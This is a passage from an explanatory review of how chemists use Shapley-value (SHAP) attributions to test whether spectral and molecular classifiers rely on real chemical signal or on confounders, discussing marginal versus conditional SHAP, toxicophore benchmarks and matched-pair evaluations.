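# Using Shapley-value attributions to test whether a classifier relies on chemical signal or on confounding features

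## What a Shapley attribution measures and how it is used as a test

Chemists train classifiers to sort samples into classes, such as "contaminated" or "clean" for a powder and "toxic" or "harmless" for a compound, using spectra, gas-sensor readings or molecular structure. Researchers usually judge such a model by its accuracy on test samples held out of training. High accuracy is good evidence that the model will do well on more samples from the same source, but poor evidence of how it tells the classes apart. If one spectrometer recorded most of the contaminated samples and another most of the clean ones, and the test samples came from the same two machines, a classifier that recognises the machine can score almost as well as one that recognises the contaminant. In *Causal responsibility based explainable AI for vibrational spectroscopy*, Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe the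 same difficulty in medical work, where it can be hard to tell why a model put a spectrum in a given class even when its test performance is high.

Many researchers use attributions to test whether a classifier relies on chemical signal or on confounding features. An attribution is a number that expresses how much one input feature (one wavelength, one sensor, one piece of a molecule) contributed to one prediction. The most popular kind is based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings in a game among its members. In machine learning, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. Štrumbelj and Kononenko were the first of the two groups to explain single predictions this way, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) recount in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting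 Model Predictions*, later gave the family its present name, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), and released software for it.

Chemists took up SHAP quickly. Rodríguez-Pérez and Bajorath (2020), in *Interpretation of machine learning models using shapley values*, applied it to models of drug activity and gave detecting model bias as one reason to want explanations. For spectra, Contreras and Bocklitz (2024), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for spectroscopy data*, found 21 journal studies up to June 2023 that used any explanation method, none from before 2020. Nine of them used SHAP, more than any other method. *SPEAR* (August 2026), which proposes an alternative, describes SHAP as the usual way to make machine learning explainable now. Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Model eXplainer*, state the hope behind much of this work, that an explanation should help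 to tell genuine signals from cues that come from the instrument.

Suppose a technician wants to use infrared spectroscopy to separate powder contaminated with acetone from clean powder. Acetone absorbs strongly near 1,715 cm⁻¹ (the wavenumber, or position in the spectrum). The height of the peak there is the chemical signal, meaning variation in the input that comes from the substance the label names. The detector's readings also vary a little from scan to scan, whatever the powder, and this variation is noise. Now suppose that the contaminated batches arrived mostly in July and the clean ones mostly in January. July air is damp, and the model receives a humidity reading along with the peak height. The season influenced both the humidity and the mix of labels, so it is a confounder, a variable that influences both the input and the label, or the way someone collected them, and so links them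 without chemistry. The humidity reading is the feature through which the season affects the model.

Noise can mislead a classifier too. With thirty powders and a thousand wavelengths, the noise at some wavelength will correlate with the labels by chance. Testing on new samples usually exposes this mistake, but it won't expose the humidity problem if those samples were also collected in July and January.

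### The Shapley formula

Let *N* be the set of all *d* features. A value function *v* is the rule that fixes the model's output when only the features in some set *S* are known. The Shapley value of feature *i* is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in output when feature *i* is added to the known features *S*. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* in a random ordering of the features. So the Shapley value is the average change in output from adding feature *i*, over all orderings of the features.

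Two features can be added in only two orders. For example, the model's output for one July sample might be an estimated contamination probability of 0.50 with neither feature known, 0.70 with only the peak known, 0.80 with only the humidity known, and 0.90 with both known.

| Order | Change from the peak | Change from humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, then humidity | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
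| Humidity, then peak | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The peak adds less when humidity comes first, because the output is already high by then. Shapley values average over the two orders because neither is more correct. If the powder does contain acetone, the prediction is right and counts towards the model's accuracy, even though humidity contributed more to it than the peak did.

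The attributions 0.15 and 0.25 add up to 0.40, which is the final output of 0.90 minus the starting 0.50. In general, the attributions of a sample sum to its prediction minus the average prediction. Sarpong and Commey call this property efficiency and list three others. Two features that contribute equally to every set receive equal values (symmetry). A feature that never changes *v* receives zero (dummy). The values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game (additivity), so the attributions of an average of many decision trees are the average of the trees' attributions. Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule with all four properties. Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula from a slightly different list, which includes consistency. This property means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every set of other features,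 its attribution does not decrease.

Efficiency and the dummy property matter most for detecting a confounder. Efficiency means that the attributions sum to the total being explained, so humidity's 0.25 is part of the same 0.40 that includes the peak's share. Whether the dummy property gives zero to a feature the model ignores depends on the value function.

### Marginal and conditional SHAP

An ordinary model cannot run on half a spectrum. Something has to stand in for the unknown features, and SHAP takes it from background data, a set of reference samples. In marginal SHAP, the known features keep the values of the sample under study, and the unknown ones take their values from background samples drawn without regard to the known ones. In conditional SHAP, the unknown features take only values that go with the known ones. In symbols,

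$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

where *f* is the model, *x* the sample, *X* a random background sample and *S̄* the set of unknown features. The two agree when the features are independent of one another. In a spectrum they never are, since neighbouring wavelengths rise and fall together.

A simple model shows how much they can differ. Let *p* be the peak height and *h* the humidity, both standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The model is *f = p*, which does not use humidity, and the sample has *p = h = 1*. Under marginal SHAP, the expected output is 0 when neither feature is known, 0 when only *h* is known, and 1 whenever *p* is known, so the attribution is 1 for the peak and 0 for humidity.

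Under conditional SHAP, knowing that *h* = 1 raises the expected peak height to 0.8, assuming a linear relation between the two. Humidity therefore adds 0.8 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, an average of 0.4. The peak adds 1 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, an average of 0.6. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, shows that in a linear model of two such features, the unused one generally receives (ρ/2)·β·x, where ρ is the correlation, β is the model's weight on the used feature and x is the value of the unused one. With ρ = 0.8, β = 1 and x = 1, this also gives 0.4. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider the extreme case of two binary features that are always equal, where the model uses only one but conditional SHAP splits the credit evenly.

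The attribution of 0.4 is consistent with the dummy property, which requires a zero attribution only for features that never change *v*. Under the conditional rule, *h* changes *v* even though it never changes *f*. But for a technician who wants to know whether the classifier relies on humidity, the 0.4 wrongly suggests that it does.

The literature disagrees about which rule to prefer. Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal SHAP because a model is a technical system whose inputs cause its output, so the way to learn what one input does is to set its value directly and leave the others unchanged. Rozenfeld agrees and criticizes the conditional rule more sharply, arguing that it treats every correlation as if it were causal, first in one direction and then in the other, and averages the two.

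Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. They call marginal SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data", and they tried both on two tasks. For the first, they modelled the risk that a borrower would default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of the top-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. For the second, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes because it passed credit on to genes that the model had dropped.

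The hunt for a confounder looks more like the loan case than the gene case, since the question concerns one particular classifier. There is an exception worth keeping in mind. Chen and colleagues also trained a model of five-year mortality on a health survey of 25,535 people and left body mass index out of it. Marginal SHAP gave the index zero and conditional SHAP gave it a share, because it correlates with features that the model does use. They point out that this can reveal dependence on something a modeller deliberately excluded. The serial number of a spectrometer is seldom an input, yet its trace may run through every spectrum, and a conditional attribution to the serial number would show it. (So, as they admit of their own case, would an ordinary correlation analysis.)

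Marginal SHAP feeds the model impossible inputs, such as Rozenfeld's example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. In spectroscopy, the equivalent is a curve that combines the top of a peak from one sample with the flanks from another. No instrument would record such a curve, and the training data contain none. An unused feature still gets exactly zero, because the output doesn't depend on it for any input, possible or not. A nonzero value proves only that the output depends on the feature for some inputs, which may all be curves that never occur. Rozenfeld treats this as a practical problem that better data or better models can reduce. That may be optimistic for spectra, because their features are so strongly correlated.

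A SHAP value of zero does not prove that the model ignores a feature. For a linear model, marginal SHAP reduces to the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the sample's value and the background average. If the background data come only from July, a July sample's humidity is close to that average, so humidity receives an attribution close to zero however heavily the model weights it. Background data from both seasons would reveal the dependence. *SPEAR* warns that SHAP values for spectra and diffraction data are sensitive to the background, and that SHAP can spread importance across correlated regions in ways that have no clear physical interpretation.

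Published papers often don't state which value function they use, and the history of SHAP adds to the confusion. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional rule, but that rule is hard to compute, so they estimated it as if the features were independent, which amounts to the marginal rule. Lamens and Bajorath (2025) report in *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods* that most estimators still work this way. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation better than the definition, and wrote their paper partly to stop others from "improving" it.

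### From one prediction to a ranking

The exact formula needs the value of every possible set of features, 2 to the power *d* of them, which Sarpong and Commey put out of reach beyond about 20 features. A spectrum has hundreds or thousands, so researchers use faster algorithms:

- TreeSHAP follows the branches of decision trees and computes exact values for whole ensembles of trees in a manageable time.
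- KernelSHAP works with any model: it runs the model on a selection of feature sets and obtains the attributions by a weighted linear regression.
- DeepSHAP passes contributions backwards through a neural network, layer by layer, relative to background samples.
- GradientSHAP averages a network's gradients at points between background samples and the input, and scales them by how far the input lies from the background.

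Only TreeSHAP is exact in ordinary use, and for neural networks two estimators can give quite different explanations of the same prediction.

All of these explain single predictions. To rank features over a whole data set, researchers average the absolute values of the attributions, as Chen and colleagues did with their genes. Without absolute values, positive and negative attributions would cancel. If humidity gets +0.25 for a July sample and −0.25 for a January one, its plain average is zero, but its mean absolute value is 0.25. The ranking can still obscure features that matter in only a few cases, since a feature that decides 2% of the cases and has no effect on the rest will rank near the bottom.

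### The test as researchers run it

The usual procedure starts with a trained classifier that has satisfactory accuracy on test samples. The researcher computes SHAP values, ranks the features and compares the top ones with known chemistry, using tables of absorption bands for a spectrum or substructures with a known effect for a molecule. If the top features match, the researcher concludes that the model has learned chemistry. If they fall in a part of the spectrum without absorption bands or on a humidity channel, the researcher suspects a confounder.

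Contreras, Vyas and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to saliva in *ATR-FTIR Spectroscopy of Saliva and Machine Learning as a Screening Test*. They collected samples from 24 patients with Sjögren's disease, an autoimmune condition that dries out the mouth and eyes, and from 23 healthy donors. They measured five infrared spectra per sample and trained a neural network, using only the women in the main analysis so that sex would not be a confounder. The network classified 79% of the participants correctly. They then computed SHAP values for zones of the spectrum rather than for single wavenumbers. The largest attributions fell between 825 and 1,210 cm⁻¹, a range that includes vibrations of proteins, nucleic acids and carbohydrates. They concluded that the model relies on patterns that coincide with known biochemical changes in the disease.

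The match is real, but it gives little support to the claim that the classifier relies on chemical signal, because almost any high-ranking zone could have been given a biochemical reading. The zones are wide, and the team's own table assigns the band at 1,072 cm⁻¹ to proteins, nucleic acids or carbohydrates, which cover much of what saliva contains. The team had also cropped the spectra in advance to the region where most molecular bands lie.

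Contreras and colleagues report a second difficulty. When they divided the spectrum more finely, two neighbouring zones (956–1,030 and 1,030–1,170 cm⁻¹) received attributions of opposite sign. In the coarser division, the two formed a single zone with a positive attribution. They attribute this to their preprocessing, which standardises each spectrum as a whole, so that the network learned the ratio between the two zones rather than the height of either. From the finer plot alone, a reader might have concluded that one substance had increased and another decreased. Ribeiro and colleagues raise a similar objection to using SHAP at single wavelengths. They argue that its designers did not have continuous, strongly correlated measurements in mind, and that analysts have to regroup the scattered values into chemically meaningful zones afterwards.

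Blake and colleagues tested how well attributions find the right peaks by using artificial spectra in which the peak positions were known. They built the spectra from a library of pure substances and added peaks at fixed positions to mark the classes, for instance one at 783 cm⁻¹ for the first class and two, at 497 and 1,485 cm⁻¹, for the second. A small neural network learned to separate the classes with 99.9% accuracy. They then measured how much of each method's total attribution fell inside the added peaks. Their own method scored 0.56, while GradientSHAP and an image-analysis method called Grad-CAM each scored 0.26 or less. With SHAP, then, at least about three quarters of the attribution lay outside the added peaks. Some of it may still reflect what the network used, because Blake and colleagues had rescaled every spectrum to a common mean and spread. After such rescaling, an extra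 peak slightly shifts all the other points, which a network could pick up. Still, the result is a reason not to read much into a modest attribution in a region without chemical signal.

SHAP did better on a less strict task, in which the classes differed by the presence of DNA. DNA has many peaks, and SHAP assigned importance to more of the known ones than the other methods did. A method that spreads its attributions widely will tend to do well on that measure.

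### Three questions in one

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, observe that people often assume attributions can show whether a model is "correct". The assumption runs together three questions about a feature:

- Does the model use it?
- Does it carry information about the label?
- Does it cause the label?

Marginal SHAP can indicate whether the classifier uses a feature, subject to the reservations above about background data and impossible inputs. A direct check is to change the humidity value in the input file and see whether the output changes.

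SHAP does not measure whether a feature is informative about the true labels, because its formulas contain only the model and the background data. If the technician shuffled the labels at random before training, the resulting classifier would be worthless, but SHAP would still produce a full set of attributions that sum to each prediction minus the average. Anyone who wants to know whether humidity is informative has to look at the labels, for example by comparing the humidity readings of contaminated and clean batches. A model may not use every informative feature. It may ignore acetone's other absorption peaks, for example, because the first peak was enough. A model can also use a feature that is uninformative about the label by itself but helps to remove interference from another feature (a suppressor).

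In a spectrum, the label normally causes the feature: acetone produces the peak. In molecules, the feature can cause the label, since a reactive group may be what makes a compound toxic. In both cases, it is useful to know whether the link between feature and label comes from the substance itself and would therefore hold in another season or on another instrument. In the July data, the model uses humidity, and humidity carries information about the label, but the link between them does not come from the substance. The technician could settle the matter at the bench by adding acetone to clean powder in January. Marginal SHAP is also called "interventional", which can be confusing because, as Janzing and colleagues are careful to say, the intervention changes a number that enters the model. It does not change the powder itself.

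Blake and colleagues make the same distinction for medicine. A model that relies on a shortcut can have a perfectly faithful explanation, and a highlighted band does not prove a disease mechanism. The saliva study shows how a model could rely on a shortcut even when every top-ranked zone is chemical. Its patients were all under active treatment and had dry mouths, while its healthy donors had no dryness. A medicine that alters saliva would alter its protein bands. The network could then use those bands to identify patients, and the attributions would match the reference table, even though the signal came from the treatment and not the disease. More SHAP plots could not address this problem, but Contreras and colleagues plan a comparison that would, between their patients and people who take many medicines for other reasons.

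## Toxic groups in molecules: attributions checked against known chemistry

Molecules allow a stricter check than the saliva spectra did, because chemists often know which atoms make a molecule toxic before anyone trains a model. Decades of testing have linked certain small groups of atoms, called toxicophores, to particular kinds of harm. For example, an epoxide, a strained ring of two carbons and an oxygen, is a well-known cause of mutations. If a classifier relies on chemical signal when it labels an epoxide mutagenic, the attributions should fall mainly on those three atoms.

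Khasanova and Tetko (2026), in *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction*, used this check to address a dispute about attribution methods. Hartog, Tetko and two colleagues had reported in 2024 that different methods often highlighted different parts of the same molecule. They saw similar inconsistencies even in networks with random, untrained weights. Khasanova and Tetko suspected that the problem lay in the models, which had not been very accurate, rather than in the methods.

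### Five methods on two tasks

Their classifier takes a molecule as a line of text in the SMILES notation, where "CCO" stands for ethanol. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, turns each character into 64 numbers, and convolutional layers then look for patterns of 1 to 20 consecutive characters. Khasanova and Tetko first trained it to detect ten functional groups, such as nitro and hydroxyl groups. A simple program can find these groups without error, so the right atoms are certain. The classifier reached an AUROC of 1.0. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive sample above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

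They then compared five attribution methods:

- GradientSHAP, with an all-zero input plus random noise in place of background data from real molecules.
- Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's gradients along a straight path from an all-zero input to the molecule.
- DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input and passes the differences back to the characters.
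- Occlusion, which blanks one character at a time and records the change in the output.
- Grad-CAM, which works from the convolutional layers and so tends to mark regions rather than single characters.

The second task was predicting mutagenicity, as measured by the Ames test, which exposes *Salmonella* bacteria to a compound and counts the mutations. The data set has results for 7,255 compounds. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.85, close to the best published results. In the three examples that Khasanova and Tetko discuss, all five methods marked the documented toxicophore: an epoxide ring, a bromine atom on a carbon chain, and a nitroso group (N=O). Grad-CAM also marked neighbouring atoms.

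They write that the methods "consistently" highlighted the right atoms, but they report no hit rate. The direct evidence is a handful of example maps. For the data set as a whole they measured only how far the methods agreed with each other, using the cosine distance between two attribution maps **a** and **b**:

$$d(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=1-\frac{\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b}{\lVert\mathbf a\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf b\rVert}$$

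The distance is 0 when the maps have the same shape. These are the averages over positive cases (molecules that contain the group, or that are mutagenic):

| GradientSHAP compared with | Functional groups (AUROC 1.0) | Mutagenicity (AUROC 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Occlusion | 0.030 | 0.018 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.18 |

With an all-zero baseline, GradientSHAP is little more than Integrated Gradients with added noise, so one would expect a distance as small as 0.0001 between them whatever the network had learned. Occlusion works differently, so it provides a better check.

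The small distances are also partly due to rescaling. Khasanova and Tetko rescaled each map so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1. If a molecule has 30 characters, one with a strong positive attribution, one with an equally strong negative attribution, and the rest with zero, rescaling moves the zeros to 0.5. A second map that marks two different characters in the same way is then only 0.06 away from the first. Grad-CAM, by contrast, can appear far from the other maps even when it marks the same group, because it discards negative values and its zeros stay at 0.

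### What happens when the labels get worse

To see how the explanations depend on the quality of the model, Khasanova and Tetko flipped 0, 5, 15, 25, 35, 40 or 50% of the mutagenicity training labels at random, from "mutagenic" to "harmless" or the reverse. At each level they measured the classifier's AUROC, applied the five methods and recalculated the distances.

As the AUROC fell, the methods' attributions gradually diverged, and the distances between them varied more from molecule to molecule. At an AUROC of 0.66, all five methods still identified the epoxide ring in the example molecule, but the attributions were weaker and extended to a carbon outside the ring. Agreement dropped sharply at an AUROC of around 0.65. Khasanova and Tetko call this an "explainability cliff" and advise checking a model's accuracy before drawing conclusions from its attributions.

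The advice is sound, but 0.65 should not be treated as a general threshold. It is an AUROC, although they often call it accuracy, and it comes from seven noise levels on one data set. Some of the distances levelled off or fell at intermediate noise. On a second data set, about which compounds pass from the blood into the brain, the decline was more gradual. At the highest noise level, half of all labels were flipped at random, so they contained no information about mutagenicity and there was no chemical signal to explain.

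GradientSHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed closely at every noise level, including the one at which the classifier was worthless. Agreement among these three methods therefore doesn't show whether a classifier is any good.

### Poor models or poor methods?

Khasanova and Tetko infer that earlier disagreements came mainly from unreliable models, not from the attribution methods. This is plausible for the transformers that Hartog and colleagues tested, which scored between 0.64 and 0.72, close to the cliff. But the noise experiment shows only that a bad model can produce disagreement, not that a good model prevents it. Khasanova and Tetko's own table gives a reason to doubt that it does, because the methods agreed more closely on mutagenicity, where the AUROC was 0.85, than on functional groups, where it was 1.0. Accuracy alone would predict the reverse, but the tasks also differ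 in other ways, so this result doesn't refute their explanation.

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) provide better evidence in *B-XAIC Dataset*, with a benchmark of 50,000 real molecules. Each of its seven tasks has labels set by a fixed rule about structure, such as whether a molecule contains boron, an indole (a particular pair of fused rings) or more than four rings. They trained graph neural networks, which treat atoms as nodes and pass information along the bonds. The best type of network was almost perfect on most tasks.

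Proszewska and colleagues also checked whether these networks used the right atoms, by changing those atoms to carbon and rerunning the networks. They measured performance by the F1 score, which penalises both missed positives and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect classifier. The score fell from 99.8% to 0 for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole. On a harder task, recognising 480 patterns known to cause false results in drug screens, it fell only from 94% to 40%, so that network may have used other cues as well.

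Even so, the explanations were often wrong. A method that estimates Shapley values by sampling ranked the pattern's atoms above the others with an average AUROC of 0.83. In molecules without the pattern, where no atom should stand out, it still singled some out about half the time. SubgraphX, which uses Shapley values to score connected pieces of a molecule, did so only 6% of the time but was worse at locating patterns that were present (AUROC 0.74). Excluding misclassified molecules hardly changed the scores.

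For someone looking for a confounder, the highlighted atoms in pattern-free molecules are false alarms, because they suggest that the classifier relies on an irrelevant fragment when it does not. The criterion may be slightly too strict for Shapley methods, though. Under the efficiency property, the attributions must sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, even when the prediction depends on a pattern being absent, and that total need not be divided evenly among the atoms.

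In *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues tested one reason why the methods fail. Many of them hide an atom by setting its features to zero. This creates an impossible molecule, much as marginal SHAP creates impossible spectra, and the bonds around the blank atom still reveal the shape of what was there. The researchers took pairs of molecules with a common core, hid everything outside the core and ran a solubility model on both. If the hiding had worked, the two predictions would have been identical. Where the hidden fragment was attached at a single point, the average difference was 2.81 with nothing hidden and still 2.08 after zeroing. Replacing the fragment with realistic alternatives and averaging the predictions reduced the difference to 1.68, although this produced valid molecules for only 88% of the pairs.

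So the methods have faults that a good model does not fix. Khasanova and Tetko are still partly right. Proszewska and colleagues compared several types of network and found that better models tended to have better explanations on the four tasks with larger patterns (correlations of 0.50 to 0.93). They found almost no relation for single atoms.

### Accurate models that learned the wrong rule

Random label noise is also a poor model of confounding. Noise weakens every link between structure and label, so accuracy visibly falls, whereas a confounder adds a link and can leave accuracy high, as in the example of the two spectrometers. If most of the mutagenic compounds in a collection came from one manufacturer, whose products share a harmless side chain, a classifier could rely on the side chain and all five methods might agree on it. Comparing the attributions with known toxicophores would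 reveal the problem, but the high AUROC and the agreement among methods would not.

Khasanova and Tetko came a little closer to this situation when they changed the labels of compounds with one toxicophore. The attributions became unstable mainly for that group and stayed comparatively stable elsewhere. An overall accuracy figure could easily hide this kind of damage.

Seven years earlier, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2019) showed in *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry* that a model can be almost perfectly accurate and still have learned the wrong rule. They invented 16 rules for when a molecule "binds" to an imaginary protein, for example "contains a naphthalene and no primary amine", and used them to label real molecules from a public database. The labels had no noise, and the team balanced the data so that every combination of the groups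 in a rule was equally common. They then trained two kinds of graph neural network and computed attributions with Integrated Gradients.

To score the attributions, they ranked the atoms of each molecule and calculated an AUROC with the atoms named in the rule as the positives. For groups that had to be absent, they reversed the signs first. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, the preprint of the same study, list the results for all the rules. Five of them, for one of the two networks, show the pattern:

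| Rule for binding | AUROC of the classifier | AUROC of the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| fluoride and unbranched alkane and (primary amine or no alcohol) | 0.999 | 0.67 |

A low score in the last column could mean that the network had learned the wrong rule or that the attributions misrepresented the network. To find out which, McCloskey and colleagues edited molecules at the atoms that had received misplaced attributions. One molecule contained the required amine, ether and phenyl, and the network gave it a 0.97 probability of binding, but several atoms in irrelevant rings had high attributions. They changed those atoms and moved the amine one carbon further away. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but the probability fell to 0.20. They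 found at least one such edit for every rule with a low attribution score, and concluded that the networks had learned the wrong rules.

This is a stronger use of attributions than matching them against a table, because each suspicion led to a testable prediction about the model. A control would have made it stronger still, since the team chose the edits by hand and doesn't report how often similar edits elsewhere in the molecule would have fooled the network. The team also built a much larger test set by applying nearly every chemically valid combination of up to two small changes to each test molecule. On this set, the networks did worse on almost all the rules, so the weaknesses were real, but this doesn't show how much the attributions helped find them.

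Their last example used compounds collected for a real protein, the beta-2 adrenergic receptor. They took one hypothesis about what makes a molecule bind to it (a benzene ring joined by two carbons to a charged amine) and relabelled the compounds to match. The network's AUROC was 1.0, but its attributions had an AUROC of 0.11, far worse than random ranking. Only the charged amine was consistently highlighted. The amine alone was apparently enough to pick out the positives in this collection, and the network still gave a binding probability of 0.995 to a slightly altered molecule that broke the rule.

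McCloskey and colleagues recommend testing a data set by writing down the suspected mechanism, relabeling the compounds according to it, and checking whether a network trained on the new labels finds the mechanism. If the network fails on these clean labels, there is little reason to trust it on the real ones.

Later work extended these tests to other models and to real binding data. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) tested models that use a fingerprint, a list of bits that each mark whether certain small substructures occur in a molecule. It scored irrelevant atoms that an attribution marks separately from relevant atoms that it misses. *Meaningful machine learning models and machine-learned pharmacophores from fragment screening campaigns* (2022) used measured binding data. It compared the highlighted atoms with a large set of annotations that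 experts had made before the modelling began, and also checked the atoms' position in the binding site. The models found the important regions for a wide range of proteins. In *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions*, four methods, including GradientSHAP, often picked overlapping sets of atoms, which tended to touch the protein. Contact with the protein is a looser standard than an invented rule, since an atom can touch a protein without contributing much to the binding.

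### Pairs of molecules that differ in one fragment

For most properties nobody has a list of the right atoms. Janssen, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *When machine learning models learn chemistry I*, get around this with matched molecular pairs, which are two molecules that are identical except for one small fragment. If replacing a bromine with a hydrogen changes the prediction, the attributions of the two molecules should differ by a similar amount, and the difference should lie in the fragment that changed. Their software, WISP, finds such pairs in a data set and calculates

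$$\Delta_{\text{attr}}=\sum_{i\in V_1}a_i-\sum_{i\in V_2}a_i,\qquad \Delta_{\text{pred}}=f(x_1)-f(x_2)$$

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the atoms of the changed fragment in the two molecules, *a* is an atom's attribution and *f* is the model. The main score is r², the squared correlation between the two differences over all pairs, which runs from 0 to 1. WISP also repeats the calculation with all the atoms of each molecule, and compares the result with the measured change as well as the predicted one. The comparison with the prediction tests the attribution method. The comparison with the measurement tests the method and the model together.

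Janssen and colleagues calibrated the score on Crippen logP, which estimates how strongly a compound prefers oil to water by adding a fixed contribution for each type of atom, so the true attributions are known exactly. With these as the attributions, r² for the changed fragment was 0.93. It was below 1 because an atom's type depends on its neighbours, so changing a fragment also changes the contributions just outside it. With attributions computed from a trained graph network, r² was 0.77 on test molecules.

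On measured logP, a support vector model clearly had not learned the chemistry, even though its attributions described the model well. Over whole molecules, the attributions followed the model's predictions very closely, with an r² of 0.96 in both training and test data. Against the measured values, r² was 0.87 for training molecules but 0.17 for test molecules. A graph network did better on the test molecules, with an r² of 0.41.

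*When machine learning models learn chemistry II* (Janssen, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026), from the same team, compared SHAP with two other methods on compounds that block factor Xa, a protein involved in blood clotting. The model was a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on fingerprints. One of the other methods, from RDKit, removes the fingerprint bits that an atom switches on and records the change in the prediction. The other, the team's own "atom attributor", replaces each atom with other elements and averages the changes in the prediction.

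| Method | Whole molecule vs predicted change, training (r²) | Changed fragment vs predicted change, training (r²) | Changed fragment has the right sign, test | Whole molecule vs measured change, test (r²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.93 | 0.57 | 74% | 0.09 |
| RDKit | 0.89 | 0.65 | 80% | 0.07 |
| Atom attributor | 0.91 | 0.66 | 72% | 0.08 |

SHAP has the best score for whole molecules and the worst for the changed fragment in the training data. Its whole-molecule score is no great achievement, because efficiency guarantees a close match, apart from whatever gets lost in translating fingerprint bits into atoms. The score for the fragment is the one that matters for finding a toxicophore or a confounder, and there SHAP put less of the change in the right place. (Variants of SHAP can also disagree with each other on fingerprints.)

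The last column is low for all three methods, although the model predicted the potency of new compounds fairly well (r² of 0.63). Two nearly identical molecules usually differ little in potency, so the model's errors can easily be larger than the difference. Janssen and colleagues also show heat maps in which a bromine correctly scores higher than an iodine in one pair, but both compounds were in the training set, so the model had already been fitted to their potencies.

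In a model of reaction yields, attributions followed the predictions well over whole molecules (r² of 0.92) but much less well in the changed fragment (0.51), mainly because of pairs in which a methyl ester replaced a nitrile group. With the RDKit method, this was partly because only 36 to 38 fingerprint bits covered the relevant bonds, compared with 70 to 369 for others. An attribution near zero can therefore mean that the input barely encodes a group, regardless of the group's effect on the reaction. The data contained only 46 pairs, so this is more an illustration than a measurement.

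Janssen and colleagues reached a much less favourable result on Ames mutagenicity than Khasanova and Tetko. Their random forest classified 80% of the test compounds correctly, but the heat maps for the example pairs did not highlight carbon-bound halogens and aromatic amines, both well-known toxicophores. The r² between the attributions and the measured changes in the test set was 0.09 for the atom attributor and 0.04 for the RDKit method. They give no SHAP scores for this task. They conclude that the model relied mainly on numerical correlations and did not learn the chemistry.

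That may be right, but mutagenicity is a hard case for matched pairs. The outcome is yes or no, so many pairs show no change, and a molecule with two toxicophores can stay mutagenic after losing one. The atom attributor could also be inaccurate. The two teams used different models and different attribution methods, and each relied on a few example molecules to show whether the toxicophores were found. Running Khasanova and Tetko's network on the same matched pairs would help settle whether it learned more chemistry than the random forest.

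## Drug activity and a small neural network: two Shapley methods, two explanations

Khasanova and Tetko's network and Janssen and colleagues' random forest gave opposite impressions of what a model can learn about mutagenicity, but the two studies differed in both model and attribution method. Lamens and Bajorath kept the model fixed and changed only the method. They trained classifiers to predict drug activity and explained each one with two methods based on the Shapley value. The two explanations nearly matched for random forests but not for a small neural network, although the network was about as accurate as the forests.

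### Ten proteins and four classifiers

The compounds came from ChEMBL, a public database of about 2.4 million molecules with measured biological activity. Lamens and Bajorath chose ten proteins with more than 1,000 active compounds each, from cholinesterase (1,305) to carbonic anhydrase 1 (3,858). They kept only exact measurements from tests on a single protein and removed compounds known to interfere with such tests.

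They added an equal number of random ChEMBL compounds to each set as the "inactive" class. This label is an assumption, since most of these compounds had probably never been tested against the target protein. Using random compounds also makes the task fairly easy, because chemists usually develop active compounds as series of close relatives. A classifier can often succeed by recognising the series, and many different fragments can identify it.

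The models received each molecule as a 2,048-bit fingerprint of a type called ECFP4. For every atom, a program records the atom itself, its surroundings one bond away and its surroundings two bonds away. Each pattern it finds switches on a bit.

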